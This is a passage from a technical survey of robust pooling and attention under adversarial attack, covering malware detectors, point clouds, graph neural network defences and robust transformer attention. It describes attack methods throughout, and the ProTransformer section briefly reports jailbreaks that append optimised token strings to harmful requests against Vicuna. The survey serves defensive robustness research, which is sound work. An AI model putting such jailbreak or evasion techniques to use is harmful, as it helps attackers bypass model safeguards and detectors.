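Making the classifier monotone lowered F1 by a fifth, from 48.1 to 38.4, because signs that an app is harmless no longer count. The simple weighted sum does not seem to be the cause, since three more flexible monotone classifiers scored between 36.4 and 38.5. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to build models that are monotone by design and can approximate every monotone function of a set. So the loss on real apps probably reflects the task itself, because some harmless apps contain the same suspicious strings as malware and only their other contents tell them apart.

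Other monotone detectors lost more of their F1. For example, imposing the constraint reduced F1 by 65 per cent for DeepDrebin and by 37 per cent for a detector built from decision trees. The monotone design of Herzog and colleagues still scored slightly higher than the ordinary DeepDrebin, at 38.4 against 37.5.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary detector with maximum pooling fell from an F1 of 48.1 to 2.3, while the monotone detector stayed at 38.4. Monthly retraining on attacked apps brought the ordinary detector back to 36.7, but only to 30.3 when attackers also adapted their apps to avoid selection for human labelling.

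### Why softmax pooling is not monotone

Herzog and colleagues did not test attention pooling, so its weakness here is inferred from the formula. Because the weights sum to one, adding an element moves the pooled vector towards that element's value and lowers every coordinate where the element's value is below the pooled value. A monotone classifier does not help, because its input is already lower in those coordinates.

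Suppose an app has 199 strings, one of them malicious, and a coordinate is 1 for the malicious string and 0 for the others. If the malicious string has a score of 5 and the rest have scores of 0, the pooled coordinate is 0.43. An attacker who adds 1,000 harmless strings with scores of 0 dilutes it to 0.11. Adding instead a single harmless string with a score of 10 lowers it to 0.007, because that string dominates the average. Limiting the scores would prevent the second attack but not the first.

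The softmax denominator causes the problem. Without it, the pooled vector would be $\sum_i e^{s_i}v_i$, which cannot fall when the attacker adds elements with nonnegative values. But this is a form of sum pooling, so it would be vulnerable to accumulation, and its scale would depend on the size of the set.

### When the maximum is the fragile rule

A three-dimensional scan represents an object as a cloud of points and often includes stray points from the background or from faulty measurements. PointNet, a widely used network for such data, turns each point into a vector and takes the maximum of each coordinate across the points. In *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode* (2021), Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues replaced the maximum with an estimate of the mode, the value around which the data are most concentrated. Their fastest version sorts the values of each coordinate into equal intervals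 and returns the interval with the most values.

Training used clean models of objects from 40 categories, and stray points were added only in testing. With 50 per cent outliers, the interval method classified about 70 per cent of objects correctly. A slower method, which looks for the value with the most close neighbours, reached about 60 per cent, and an M-estimator whose loss levels off at large distances reached 40 per cent. The maximum was the most sensitive to outliers, but the mean and the median were also affected. On clean objects, the maximum scored 87 per cent and the interval method 84 per cent.

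The maximum failed even faster when the network had to label the parts of an object, such as the legs and back of a chair. Its score for overlap with the correct parts, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 to 0.42 with 5 per cent outliers. The M-estimator stayed at 0.83, and the interval method at 0.78.

A stray point raises every coordinate in which it exceeds the previous maximum, so it can raise many at once. In the malware detector, a monotone classifier made these increases harmless because only a lower score could help the attacker. Monotonicity does not give the same protection when the classifier chooses among 40 categories, because a stray point can raise the wrong category's score more than the right one's, even if no score can fall.

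When points were missing, the maximum was the most robust of the tested methods until more than 70 per cent of an object's points were gone, probably because the remaining points often have values close to the original maximum. The mode also loses its advantage when the outliers form a dense group. In real scans with 200 background points added to 1,024 object points, accuracy fell from 84 to 75 per cent with the maximum, but only from 80 to 79 per cent with the interval method. When all the background points were included, accuracy was 73 per cent with the maximum and 70 per cent with the interval method. Some of these scenes had more than 80 per cent as many background points as object points.

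Attacks by someone with full access are a harder test than random stray points. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports that such attacks lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent with maximum pooling and 14.5 per cent with the median. The median only limits the effect of a corrupted minority, so its high breakdown point gives little protection if an attacker can shift every point slightly.

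Robust pooling also comes too late if outliers have already altered the other elements. Mukhaimar and colleagues put the interval method into DGCNN, a network that computes each point's vector partly from its neighbours. With 50 per cent outliers, DGCNN's accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the simpler PointNet, although the two did equally well on clean objects. Ignoring neighbours beyond a certain distance raised DGCNN's accuracy to 51 per cent, and a version with only two layers that combine neighbouring points reached 70 per cent.

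## Robust aggregation tested on graph neural networks

Graphs are useful for testing robust pooling because a false link adds one element to the set that a node pools and, in the first layer, leaves the content of the others unchanged. Most of the experiments use citation networks, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The neural network receives data on which words occur in each abstract, along with the topics of a few papers, and learns to predict the topics of the rest.

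### Message passing and graph attention

In each layer, every node pools its own vector with those of its neighbours, an operation known as message passing. The standard design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), uses fixed weights:

$$h_v'=\sigma\left(\sum_{u}\frac{W h_u}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\right)$$

Here $u$ runs over node $v$ and its neighbours, $d$ is a node's number of links, $W$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Neighbours with fewer links get more weight. For example, one with 3 links gets twice the weight of one with 15.

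A graph attention network (GAT) uses attention pooling instead. Its original form scores neighbour $u$ of node $v$ as

$$s_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(b^\top W h_v+c^\top W h_u\right)$$

and applies a softmax over the neighbourhood. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are trained, and LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. Because LeakyReLU is an increasing function, a node with a very high $c^\top W h_u$ gets the top score in every neighbourhood it joins. An attacker who finds such a node could link it to many targets.

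### The Soft Medoid experiments

In 2020, Geisler and colleagues put the Soft Medoid into a GCN and tested it on three citation networks: Cora ML (2,810 papers), Citeseer (2,110) and PubMed (19,717). Their best version first uses diffusion to extend each node's neighbourhood. A random walk starts at the node and, at each step, has a 15 per cent chance of stopping; otherwise it follows a random link. The chance that the walk stops at a given node becomes that node's weight, so a paper with two citations can pool information from dozens of papers.

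The main results are certificates, which hold against every possible attack of a given size. To compute a certificate, the network classifies 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, there is high statistical confidence that adding or deleting a certain number of links cannot change the vote. The robustness score in the table is the share of papers that are certifiably correct with one added link, plus the share with two, and so on. The last column gives the average number of added links that correct predictions can certifiably withstand. All figures are for Cora ML.

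| Pooling | Accuracy without attack | Robustness score | Added links withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| GAT | 80.6% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Diffusion, weighted sum | 83.5% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Diffusion, coordinate-wise median | 80.1% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion, medoid | 72.4% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0% | 0.66 | 0.89 |

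The Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$ roughly triples the GCN's score. On Citeseer it raises the score about 5.5-fold, from 0.11 to 0.60, and for papers with few links the gain is up to eightfold. Even so, the best model is guaranteed to withstand fewer than one added link on average.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 increased robustness but reduced accuracy by 5 points. Below about 0.2, robustness fell again, perhaps because the rule then uses only one neighbour. The model also became more sensitive to changes in the papers' words. Its score for such changes was 2.90 at $T=0.2$, compared with 5.73 for the GCN.

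Graph attention did worse than the GCN's fixed weights on Cora ML and Citeseer, with a score of only 0.02 on Citeseer. A softmax that gives some false neighbours very high weights would explain this, but the tests measured changes in the predicted topic, not in the attention weights, so other explanations are possible.

The paper also reports accuracy under actual attacks. When a gradient-based attack changed a number of links equal to 25 per cent of those in Cora ML, the GCN's accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for the Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$. At 10 per cent, the gap was only 3 points. An attack that altered the graph before training was more damaging, leaving the GCN at 38.3 per cent and the Soft Medoid at 47.4 per cent with 25 per cent of links changed.

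Geisler and colleagues computed all these attacks on an ordinary GCN and then ran the other models on the altered graphs. Every model therefore faced the same changes, and none looked robust merely because its gradients were hard to use. But the attacks were never designed to get around the Soft Medoid.

Robust aggregation made training slower. On Cora ML, one pass through the training data took 5 milliseconds with the GCN and 41 with the Soft Medoid. With diffusion, the times were 7 and 211 milliseconds, even though the Soft Medoid used only the 64 neighbours with the largest weights.

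### How much diffusion contributes

Geisler and colleagues call methods that give nodes more neighbours "an important ingredient" of their success. When a node has only a few neighbours, a robust rule has little basis for identifying outliers, and a few false links can outnumber the true ones.

Without diffusion, the Soft Medoid scored 0.21 on Cora ML, the same as the GCN. Diffusion alone scored 0.20, so the gain came from combining the two. The 0.21 probably understates what the Soft Medoid can do alone, because that version ran at $T=50$, where it is close to a plain average.

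The follow-up paper of 2021 allows a similar comparison under attack. Geisler and colleagues replaced the Soft Medoid with the cheaper Soft Median, which compares each neighbour only with the coordinate-wise median. They used it with diffusion in a GCN and also in PPRGo, a network designed for very large graphs that replaces repeated message passing with a single diffusion step. On Cora ML, they changed a number of links equal to 10 per cent of the total, again choosing the changes with an ordinary GCN:

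| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| PPRGo, weighted sum | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| PPRGo, Soft Median | 82.1% | 77.0% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid | 81.9% | 76.1% |

Under attack, PPRGo with an ordinary weighted sum is 5.5 points more accurate than the GCN. Replacing the sum with the Soft Median adds another 7 points, for a total gain of 12.5, and lowers accuracy by only half a point when there is no attack.

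The Soft Median made much larger graphs practical. On a citation network with 111 million papers, the attack and the defence fit into 11 gigabytes of memory. The researchers estimated that earlier methods would need about an exabyte, a hundred million times more. They attacked individual papers, changing up to a quarter as many links as each paper had. The attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against ordinary PPRGo and about 30 per cent against the Soft Median version.

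### Attacks that know the defence

The strongest criticism came from a group that included three of the Soft Median's inventors. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. They grouped the defences into categories, chose seven that spanned those categories before running any experiments, and built attacks for each. The Soft Median with diffusion represented robust aggregation.

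The researchers tested the defences on Cora ML and Citeseer against attacks that changed the graph before or after training. Some attacks tried to lower accuracy across the whole graph by changing up to 15 per cent of its links. Others targeted single papers with 1 to 25 links, and could make up to twice as many changes as the paper had links. To be fair to the defences, the researchers first retuned the defences' settings for robustness against the new attacks, and did the same for the undefended GCN.

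The Soft Median computes distances only for a node's current neighbours, so the gradient used to attack it contains no information about links that do not exist yet. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore computed the distance to every node in the graph during their search for an attack, and switched off the step that keeps only the largest diffusion weights. They also started the search from a successful attack on another model, then evaluated the resulting links on the unmodified defence.

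Across the seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40 per cent on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Robustness here is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed links. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and the accuracy of one fell to 9 per cent in one setting. The Soft Median was one of only two defences that stayed more robust than the GCN in some settings, but its advantage was smaller than the original paper had reported.

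Even this result may overstate the Soft Median's robustness. For most defences, the best attack on a single paper was a brute-force search that tries every possible change near the target and keeps the most harmful. The researchers did not run it on the Soft Median because recomputing the diffusion each time took too much computation.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, also found that the Soft Median was among the best defences against adaptive attacks on single papers, and one of three that clearly beat the GCN. As the attacker changed more links, however, all three became less accurate than a simple network that uses only each paper's words, not the citations.

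### How attacks succeed despite a breakdown point of one half

These attacks do not contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that a minority of outliers cannot move the pooled vector arbitrarily far. One limitation of this guarantee is that many papers have few links. A node with $d$ neighbours pools $d+1$ elements, so with equal weights an attacker needs $d+1$ false links to make up half of the set. That is two false links for a paper with a single citation, and about five for a typical Citeseer paper, since these have about 3.5 links on average. In the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, where an attacker could make up to $2d$ changes, nearly every target paper eventually received a wrong label.

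Diffusion increases the number of elements, but the random walk reaches them all through the same few links. If a paper has one true link and an attacker adds two false ones, two thirds of the walks that leave the paper start with a false link. The walk leaves 85 per cent of the time, so 57 per cent of all walks start this way. Some of them later return, but most of the weight can still come from the attacker's side of the graph, even if it is spread over many papers.

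Attackers can also succeed when the false links are a clear minority. Suppose a node and its four neighbours have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the classifier chooses the correct topic if the pooled value is above 2.2. The median is 3. If an attacker adds links to nodes with a value of −5, the median falls to 2.5 after one link, 2 after two, 1.5 after three and 1 after four. The median breaks down only at the fifth link, but the classifier already chooses the wrong topic after the second, when two of the seven elements come from false links.

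The next layer can carry such shifts further. If false links elsewhere have lowered all five first-layer results by 1, the second layer receives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their median is 2 instead of 3, so the topic is wrong even though this node has no false links. A robust rule cannot correct the error because all the elements have shifted together, so there are no outliers to discount.

Adaptive attackers also avoid adding links that look like outliers. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a Soft Median model's predictions for single papers, the successful false links tended to join papers with more similar words than the false links used against a GCN did. Deleting true links was also unusually effective. A deletion leaves no outlier to suppress, and no pooling rule can recover the missing information.

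Geisler and colleagues measured how much the pooled vectors moved in a GCN with diffusion when an attacker changed up to 25 per cent of the links. The shift was only 20 per cent smaller with the Soft Median than with an ordinary weighted sum. The breakdown points, one half for the Soft Median and practically zero for the sum, suggest a far larger difference.

### A rule that ignores distant neighbours

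Hou and colleagues attribute the Soft Median's decline to the steady pull that each added link has on a median, however distant the new neighbour is. They propose a loss that levels off, as Welsch's does:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma\end{cases}$$

The pull of a neighbour at distance $y$ is $1-y/\gamma$, which falls to zero at $\gamma$. In the example with values from 1 to 5 and two false neighbours at −5, this loss with $\gamma=4$ keeps the estimate at 3, while the median falls to 2. The paper's network, RUNG, also includes a term that keeps each node close to its own initial vector. In the paper's tests, RUNG was more robust than earlier defences without losing accuracy on clean graphs. An attacker can exploit such a loss by choosing false neighbours just inside the cutoff. A true neighbour beyond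 the cutoff also has no pull, however informative it is.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison supports RUNG, though it tested weaker attackers. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs. On two graphs whose linked nodes often belong to different classes, changing one link after training made a GCN misclassify up to 70 per cent of the targeted nodes, compared with at most 3 per cent for RUNG. RUNG's error rate on these nodes rose to as much as 21 per cent when the link was changed before training.

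On the citation networks, the best defence was GNNGuard, which removes links between dissimilar nodes. With one link changed in Cora, it reduced the worst error rate after training from 32 to 8 per cent. On one of the other graphs, GNNGuard removed every link. Its error rate under attack was zero because the model no longer used the graph, so changing links could not affect its predictions.

Ngo and colleagues found that knowledge of the defended model made only a marginal difference to one general-purpose attack. This does not necessarily contradict the 40 per cent drop in the 2023 study, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tailored each attack to the weak points of one defence, which Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out of scope. GNNGuard ranked first in the newer study, but it was among the seven defences that lost much of their reported advantage in the earlier one, so its ranking is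 little evidence of how well it resists attackers who know how it works.

Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many links were much harder to attack, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such advantage when the number of allowed changes grew with the number of links. Both results make sense if an attacker has to change a certain share of a node's links to succeed.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) tested networks on four other graphs whose links were changed after training. The performance of GCN and GAT collapsed. A network that pools with the median was more stable, but still performed well below the paper's own method, which retrieves relevant nodes from elsewhere in the graph instead of relying on a node's neighbours.

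Adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence, are still not routine. *RGDM* (2026) calls the procedure of attacking the graph first and applying the defence afterwards "widely adopted", and adds a separate adaptive test. Exact verification checks whether any allowed change can alter a prediction, so the result does not depend on an attacker's skill. Using this method, *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) found that networks that average over neighbouring nodes were more vulnerable than the other types it examined.

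## Robust attention tested in transformers

Robust aggregation on a graph replaces an average whose weights come mostly from the links. A transformer instead computes new weights in every layer from trained queries and keys, so a robust rule has to change either those weights or the average that uses them. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) derives three such rules from an older statistical method closely related to attention.

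### Attention as kernel regression

Suppose each value is a noisy measurement of some unknown function of its key, so that $v_j=f(k_j)+\text{noise}$. To estimate the function at a query $q$, the Nadaraya–Watson method, which dates from 1964, averages the values and gives more weight to those whose keys are near $q$:

$$\hat f(q)=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

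The squared distance equals $\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert k_j\rVert^2-2q^\top k_j$. The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels. If all keys have the same length, the second term cancels too, and the weights are proportional to $e^{q^\top k_j/\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_k}$, this is ordinary softmax attention.

The condition on the keys' length matters because kernel regression and dot-product attention can weight a long key very differently. On a line with $q=1$ and $\sigma=1$, kernel regression gives a key at 10 almost no weight compared with a key at 1, because it is far from the query. The dot product gives it about 8,100 times as much weight. Normalising the keys removes outliers caused by length, but a key can still get a high score by pointing in the same direction as the query.

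The denominator, divided by the number of keys $n$, is a kernel density estimate, which places a bump of the same shape on every key and averages the bumps. The numerator comes from a similar estimate for keys and values together. Han and colleagues argue that outliers distort these estimates and therefore the attention output.

One key can change the average of the bumps by at most $1/n$ at any point, but it can still get most of the attention weight, because attention divides by the density at the query, which can be close to zero. If 195 keys each contribute $e^{-8}$ to the sum and one key contributes 1, that key supplies 94 per cent of the density and gets the same share of the weight.

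### Reweighting isolated keys

The average of the bumps minimises the total squared distance to them, if we treat each bump $\phi_j$ as a point in a space of functions. The first repair replaces the square with a robust loss, as M-estimators do for ordinary numbers. The estimate becomes $\hat p=\sum_j\omega_j\phi_j$, and with the Huber loss its weights are

$$\omega_j\propto\min\left(1,\frac{a}{r_j}\right),\qquad r_j^2=\lVert\phi_j-\hat p\rVert^2=1-2\hat p(k_j)+\lVert\hat p\rVert^2$$

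An isolated key lies where the density $\hat p(k_j)$ is low, so its distance $r_j$ is larger and its weight smaller. Attention then uses these weights:

$$h=\frac{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,v_j\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{key}}\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The combined weights no longer sum to exactly one because the weights in the numerator depend on both keys and values, while those in the denominator depend only on keys. Computing these weights properly takes several rounds, since $\hat p$ and the weights depend on each other. Han and colleagues used a single round because five rounds changed accuracy by no more than 0.15 points.

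The Huber version offers only limited protection against domination. The distance $r_j$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so with the threshold $a=0.2$ that the researchers chose for images, the factor $a/r_j$ never falls below 0.14. An isolated key's weight therefore falls by at most a factor of 7 relative to the others, the same effect as lowering its score by about 2 points. Among 196 patches, an attacker would need a score lead of about 7.2 instead of 5.3 to take half the weight.

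Hampel's loss could remove an isolated key, because the weight it gives a key falls to zero at three times the threshold. But its image results were within about 0.1 points of Huber's, so the tests probably contained few keys that needed removing.

The second repair multiplies the ordinary density estimate by a factor $\beta>1$, then finds the closest estimate whose weights are not negative and sum to one:

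$$\min_{\omega}\left\lVert\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_j\phi_j-\sum_j\omega_j\phi_j\right\rVert^2$$

Suppose nine of ten keys are nearly identical, the tenth is far away, and $\beta=1.4$. After scaling, the cluster has a total weight of 1.26 and the isolated key has 0.14, so the projection must remove 0.4 to bring the total to 1. It takes the same amount from each group until the isolated key reaches zero, then takes the rest from the cluster, which keeps a weight of 1. If all ten keys are far from one another, each loses the same amount and the weights stay equal, so the rule only works when ordinary keys form dense clusters. The rule would also remove a lone tumour tile from a slide of similar healthy tiles.

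The right $\beta$ depends on the share of outliers, and a value of 1.4 corresponds to about 29 per cent. Han and colleagues say that such assumptions about contamination may not hold, especially for text. Solving the minimisation in every layer is also slow. One iteration took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.43 for Huber reweighting and 0.35 for a standard vision transformer.

### The median of random blocks

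Median-of-means attention, the third repair, draws several random blocks of keys and computes each block's average density at the query. It then selects the block $I$ with the median density and ignores all other keys:

$$h=\frac{\sum_{j\in I}v_j\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j\in I}e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This needs no repeated reweighting and took only 0.37 seconds per iteration.

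If the blocks do not overlap, the method protects against a single high-score outlier. The block containing the outlier has the highest density at the query, so with three or more blocks it is never the median. Han and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related form of attention. The guarantee requires slightly more than two separate blocks per outlier, so a text of 256 tokens with 6 outliers needs at least 13 blocks of about 20 tokens each. Attention would then lose most of the context, and the median rule would also discard the block with the one relevant token.

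For this reason, Han and colleagues let the blocks overlap in practice. In the language tests, each block was 80 per cent as long as the full sequence. Most blocks then contain the outlier, so the median block usually does too. If every token has an 80 per cent chance of being in a block, the median of five blocks contains a dominant outlier 94 per cent of the time. If tokens can repeat within a block, the chance per block falls to about 55 per cent, and the median block contains the outlier 59 per cent of the time. Because a block has fewer distinct tokens than the full sequence, an outlier in it gets slightly more weight.

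The method may still help for a different reason. Training with part of every sequence missing could keep a network from depending on any single token.

### Results on images, text and time series

Han and colleagues trained vision transformers with 5.7 million parameters on ImageNet and language models with 44 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used the robust rules in both training and testing. The image attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. FGSM takes one gradient step, PGD takes 20, and SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. The text attack replaced some words with "AAA". The last two columns of the table give perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

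| Attention | Images, no attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Clean text | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 52.6% | 41.8% | 48.3% | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| Huber reweighting | 72.8% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 52.4% | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| Scaled and projected | 73.2% | 56.0% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Median-of-means | 71.9% | 55.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% | 34.7 | 52.1 |

The gains on attacked images are modest, at 1 to 4 points. Median-of-means attention performs best on swapped words but slightly worse than standard attention on clean data, as expected from a rule that ignores part of the input.

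The scaled and projected estimate raised accuracy on all five time-series collections tested, for example from 84.5 to 88.1 per cent on hand gestures. Median-of-means attention raised accuracy on two and lowered it on three. These tests added no outliers, so they measure general accuracy.

The large gain on swapped words depends on a baseline that a later paper did not reproduce. Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, repeat the figure of 74.6 and give the swap rate as 2.5 per cent. When Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a standard model of the same size and swapped 2.5 per cent of the words, its perplexity was 46.4, better than that of every robust model in the table.

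A similar gap appears on ImageNet-A, photographs selected because classifiers mislabel them. Han and colleagues report 0.18 per cent accuracy for standard attention and 8.29 per cent for the scaled and projected estimate. In the newer paper, a standard model of similar size and clean accuracy scored 8.2 per cent. Differences in training or in the choice of words could explain both gaps, but the size of the original improvements is now in doubt.

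### A robust average for trained models

Retraining a large model with a new form of attention takes a lot of compute. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, designed a robust layer that engineers can insert into a model after training. It keeps the attention weights $a_j$ and changes only the average.

The ordinary attention output is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$. ProTransformer replaces the square with a robust loss. The version that worked best on most language tasks uses the same loss as the graph defence RUNG, which levels off at a distance $\gamma$. Starting from the ordinary output, the layer repeats this update, three times by default:

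$$z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\max\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j-z\rVert}-\frac1\gamma,\ 0\right)$$

Hou and colleagues prove that no update increases the total loss. This does not guarantee that the layer finds the best answer, because the loss can have several low points and the starting point determines which one the layer reaches.

Suppose an outlier has the value 10, all other elements have the value 0, and $\gamma=4$. If the outlier has 30 per cent of the attention weight, the ordinary output is 3. The outlier is 7 away from this output, which is beyond the cutoff, so the first update discards it and returns 0. If the outlier has 70 per cent of the weight, the ordinary output is 7. The other elements are now beyond the cutoff, so the update discards them and returns 10. ProTransformer can thus correct for a distant value with a modest weight, but if one element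 already dominates, the update lets it determine the output entirely.

In the language tests, an attack called TextFooler replaced words in news articles with near-synonyms, which reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT from 94.2 to 19.7 per cent. The robust layer raised accuracy under attack to 39.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean articles by one point. Training on attacked examples instead gave 42.1 per cent under attack, and combining the two methods gave 56.8 per cent. The layer increased BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

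The improvement was larger on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, an ordinary vision transformer was 34.6 per cent accurate under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255, while the modified one was 77.4 per cent accurate. With a limit of 8/255, the accuracies were 0.3 and 33.4 per cent.

A gain this large without retraining calls for caution. Values beyond the cutoff have a weight of exactly zero, so no gradient reaches them through the average. A gradient attack can therefore fail even if a harmful image exists nearby. Attacks computed on the ordinary model, or attacks that use no gradients, can help check such results.

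Two other experiments used attacks optimised against the defended model. In a graph attention network, with changes to 40 per cent of the links in Cora ML, the layer raised accuracy from 56.7 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for the Soft Median. The other experiment tested jailbreaks, in which an attacker appends a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful request so that a language model complies. Strings optimised on the ordinary Vicuna model succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time against the most robust version. When Hou and colleagues optimised strings directly against the defended model, they reported an average improvement of 10.4 per cent for Vicuna, far less than the 1.8 per cent figure might suggest.

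### Changing how the score measures similarity

Elliptical Attention starts from the same kernel regression as the density repairs, but some directions count more than others when it compares a query with a key:

$$s_j=\frac{q^\top M k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The matrix $M$ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry measures how much one coordinate of the values changes from one layer to the next, relative to the coordinate that changes most. A coordinate that barely changes therefore has little effect on the score. The method adds no trained parameters.

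Nielsen and colleagues prove a bound on how far noise in the query can move the output, and the bound tightens as the entries in $M$ shrink. The proof holds the keys and values fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who alters a patch, which changes its key and value. The bound also depends on the keys, which training could enlarge to compensate for a smaller $M$.

QUEST instead removes the length of the key from the score:

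$$s_j=\frac{q^\top k_j}{\lVert k_j\rVert}$$

With QUEST, a key can no longer attract every query just by being long, but the length of each query still determines how sharp its attention is. All scores lie between $-\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert q\rVert$, so the earlier limit on weights applies with $B=\lVert q\rVert$. QUEST does not restrict query length, and a query of length 5 can give one patch among 196 up to 99 per cent of the weight. An attacker can also still turn a key towards a direction that many queries share.

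Govindarajan and colleagues mainly studied domination that develops during training. In their task, the network had to find one unusual token and read the answer from it. In half of the examples, that token also contained a fixed pattern, which offered an easy shortcut. In failed runs with standard attention, the keys for this pattern kept getting longer, and the network never learned to find the answer without it. QUEST learned the correct rule in 58 per cent of runs, more often than the alternatives. Normalising both queries and keys, a tighter restriction, almost always failed.

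The paper then compared the designs on ImageNet using ViT-Tiny, the smallest standard vision transformer. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

| Attention | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.50% | 54.23% | 43.65% | 47.17% | 26.57% |
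| QUEST | 73.33% | 56.90% | 45.26% | 50.70% | 27.29% |
| Elliptical Attention | 71.53% | 55.96% | 46.30% | 57.96% | 27.35% |
| Elliptical Attention with QUEST | 72.48% | 56.39% | 47.25% | 59.15% | 28.54% |

In this newer comparison, Elliptical Attention reaches 71.53 per cent clean accuracy, about a point below the 72.50 per cent of standard attention. Nielsen and colleagues had reported a small gain, with 72.36 per cent against 72.23. Their baseline figures are identical to those of Han and colleagues, which suggests that they did not retrain the standard model. Nielsen and colleagues' table also lists 52.3 per cent under FGSM for the density repair, although Han and colleagues had reported about 56 per cent for both reweighting methods. The newer comparison is therefore the better guide to how Elliptical Attention affects clean accuracy.

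Elliptical Attention leads standard attention by almost 11 points under SPSA but by less than 1 under AutoAttack. SPSA was clearly a weak attack in these tests, because it did less damage to every model than PGD even though it could change pixel values by 0.1, about 25 times the limit for the other attacks.

QUEST had a larger effect in the next model size, ViT-Small, where it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.2 to 41.0 per cent. But model size mattered much more than the type of attention, since the standard ViT-Small was almost 12 points more accurate than the standard tiny model.

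On text, QUEST made practically no difference to robustness in the small model. With 2.5 per cent of the words swapped, its perplexity was 46.3, compared with 46.4 for standard attention. With 5 per cent swapped, QUEST was marginally worse.

### Small changes everywhere or one large change

The image attacks in all four papers spread small changes over the whole picture, while an attacker who wants to capture attention changes one patch heavily. Results for one kind of attack poorly predict results for the other, as Fu and colleagues found when they compared faint and unlimited changes to a single patch.

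Ordinary gradient attacks such as PGD act mostly through the values, so a design may gain a few points against PGD by handling the values better, without newly limiting how much weight one patch can take. A design that does prevent one patch from dominating might also gain nothing in such a test.

FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack all target the predicted class rather than the attention scores. Running them with full access to a defended model is also a less demanding test than an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defense. An adaptive attack on median-of-means attention, for example, should average the gradient over many random draws of the blocks, since a change that works for one draw may fail for the next.

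Swapping words comes closer to the problem of a single corrupted element because it replaces whole tokens. But the attacker uses "AAA" as an arbitrary replacement and does not choose it for its attention score. Govindarajan and colleagues also show a photograph of several macaws in which noise over some of the birds made the standard model fail, while QUEST still classified the image correctly. This illustrates dependence on a few patches, but it is one picture, and the noise was not designed to attract attention.

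A direct test would let the attacker put any content in one patch and raise its score before the softmax, as Attention-Fool does. The attacker's goal would depend on the design. The patch would need up to 2 extra points of score against Huber reweighting. Against ProTransformer, it would need most of the attention weight and a value vector far from the others. Against QUEST, its key would have to point in a direction that many queries share.

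## Concentrated attention in trained models that nobody attacked

Attention often concentrates on a few elements even when every input is ordinary. In tissue-slide classifiers, those elements are mostly tiles relevant to the diagnosis, and researchers worry that the model gives too little weight to other tiles that are equally relevant. In large transformers, the elements tend to be uninformative tokens, such as punctuation marks or patches of background.

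### Ten tiles with most of the weight

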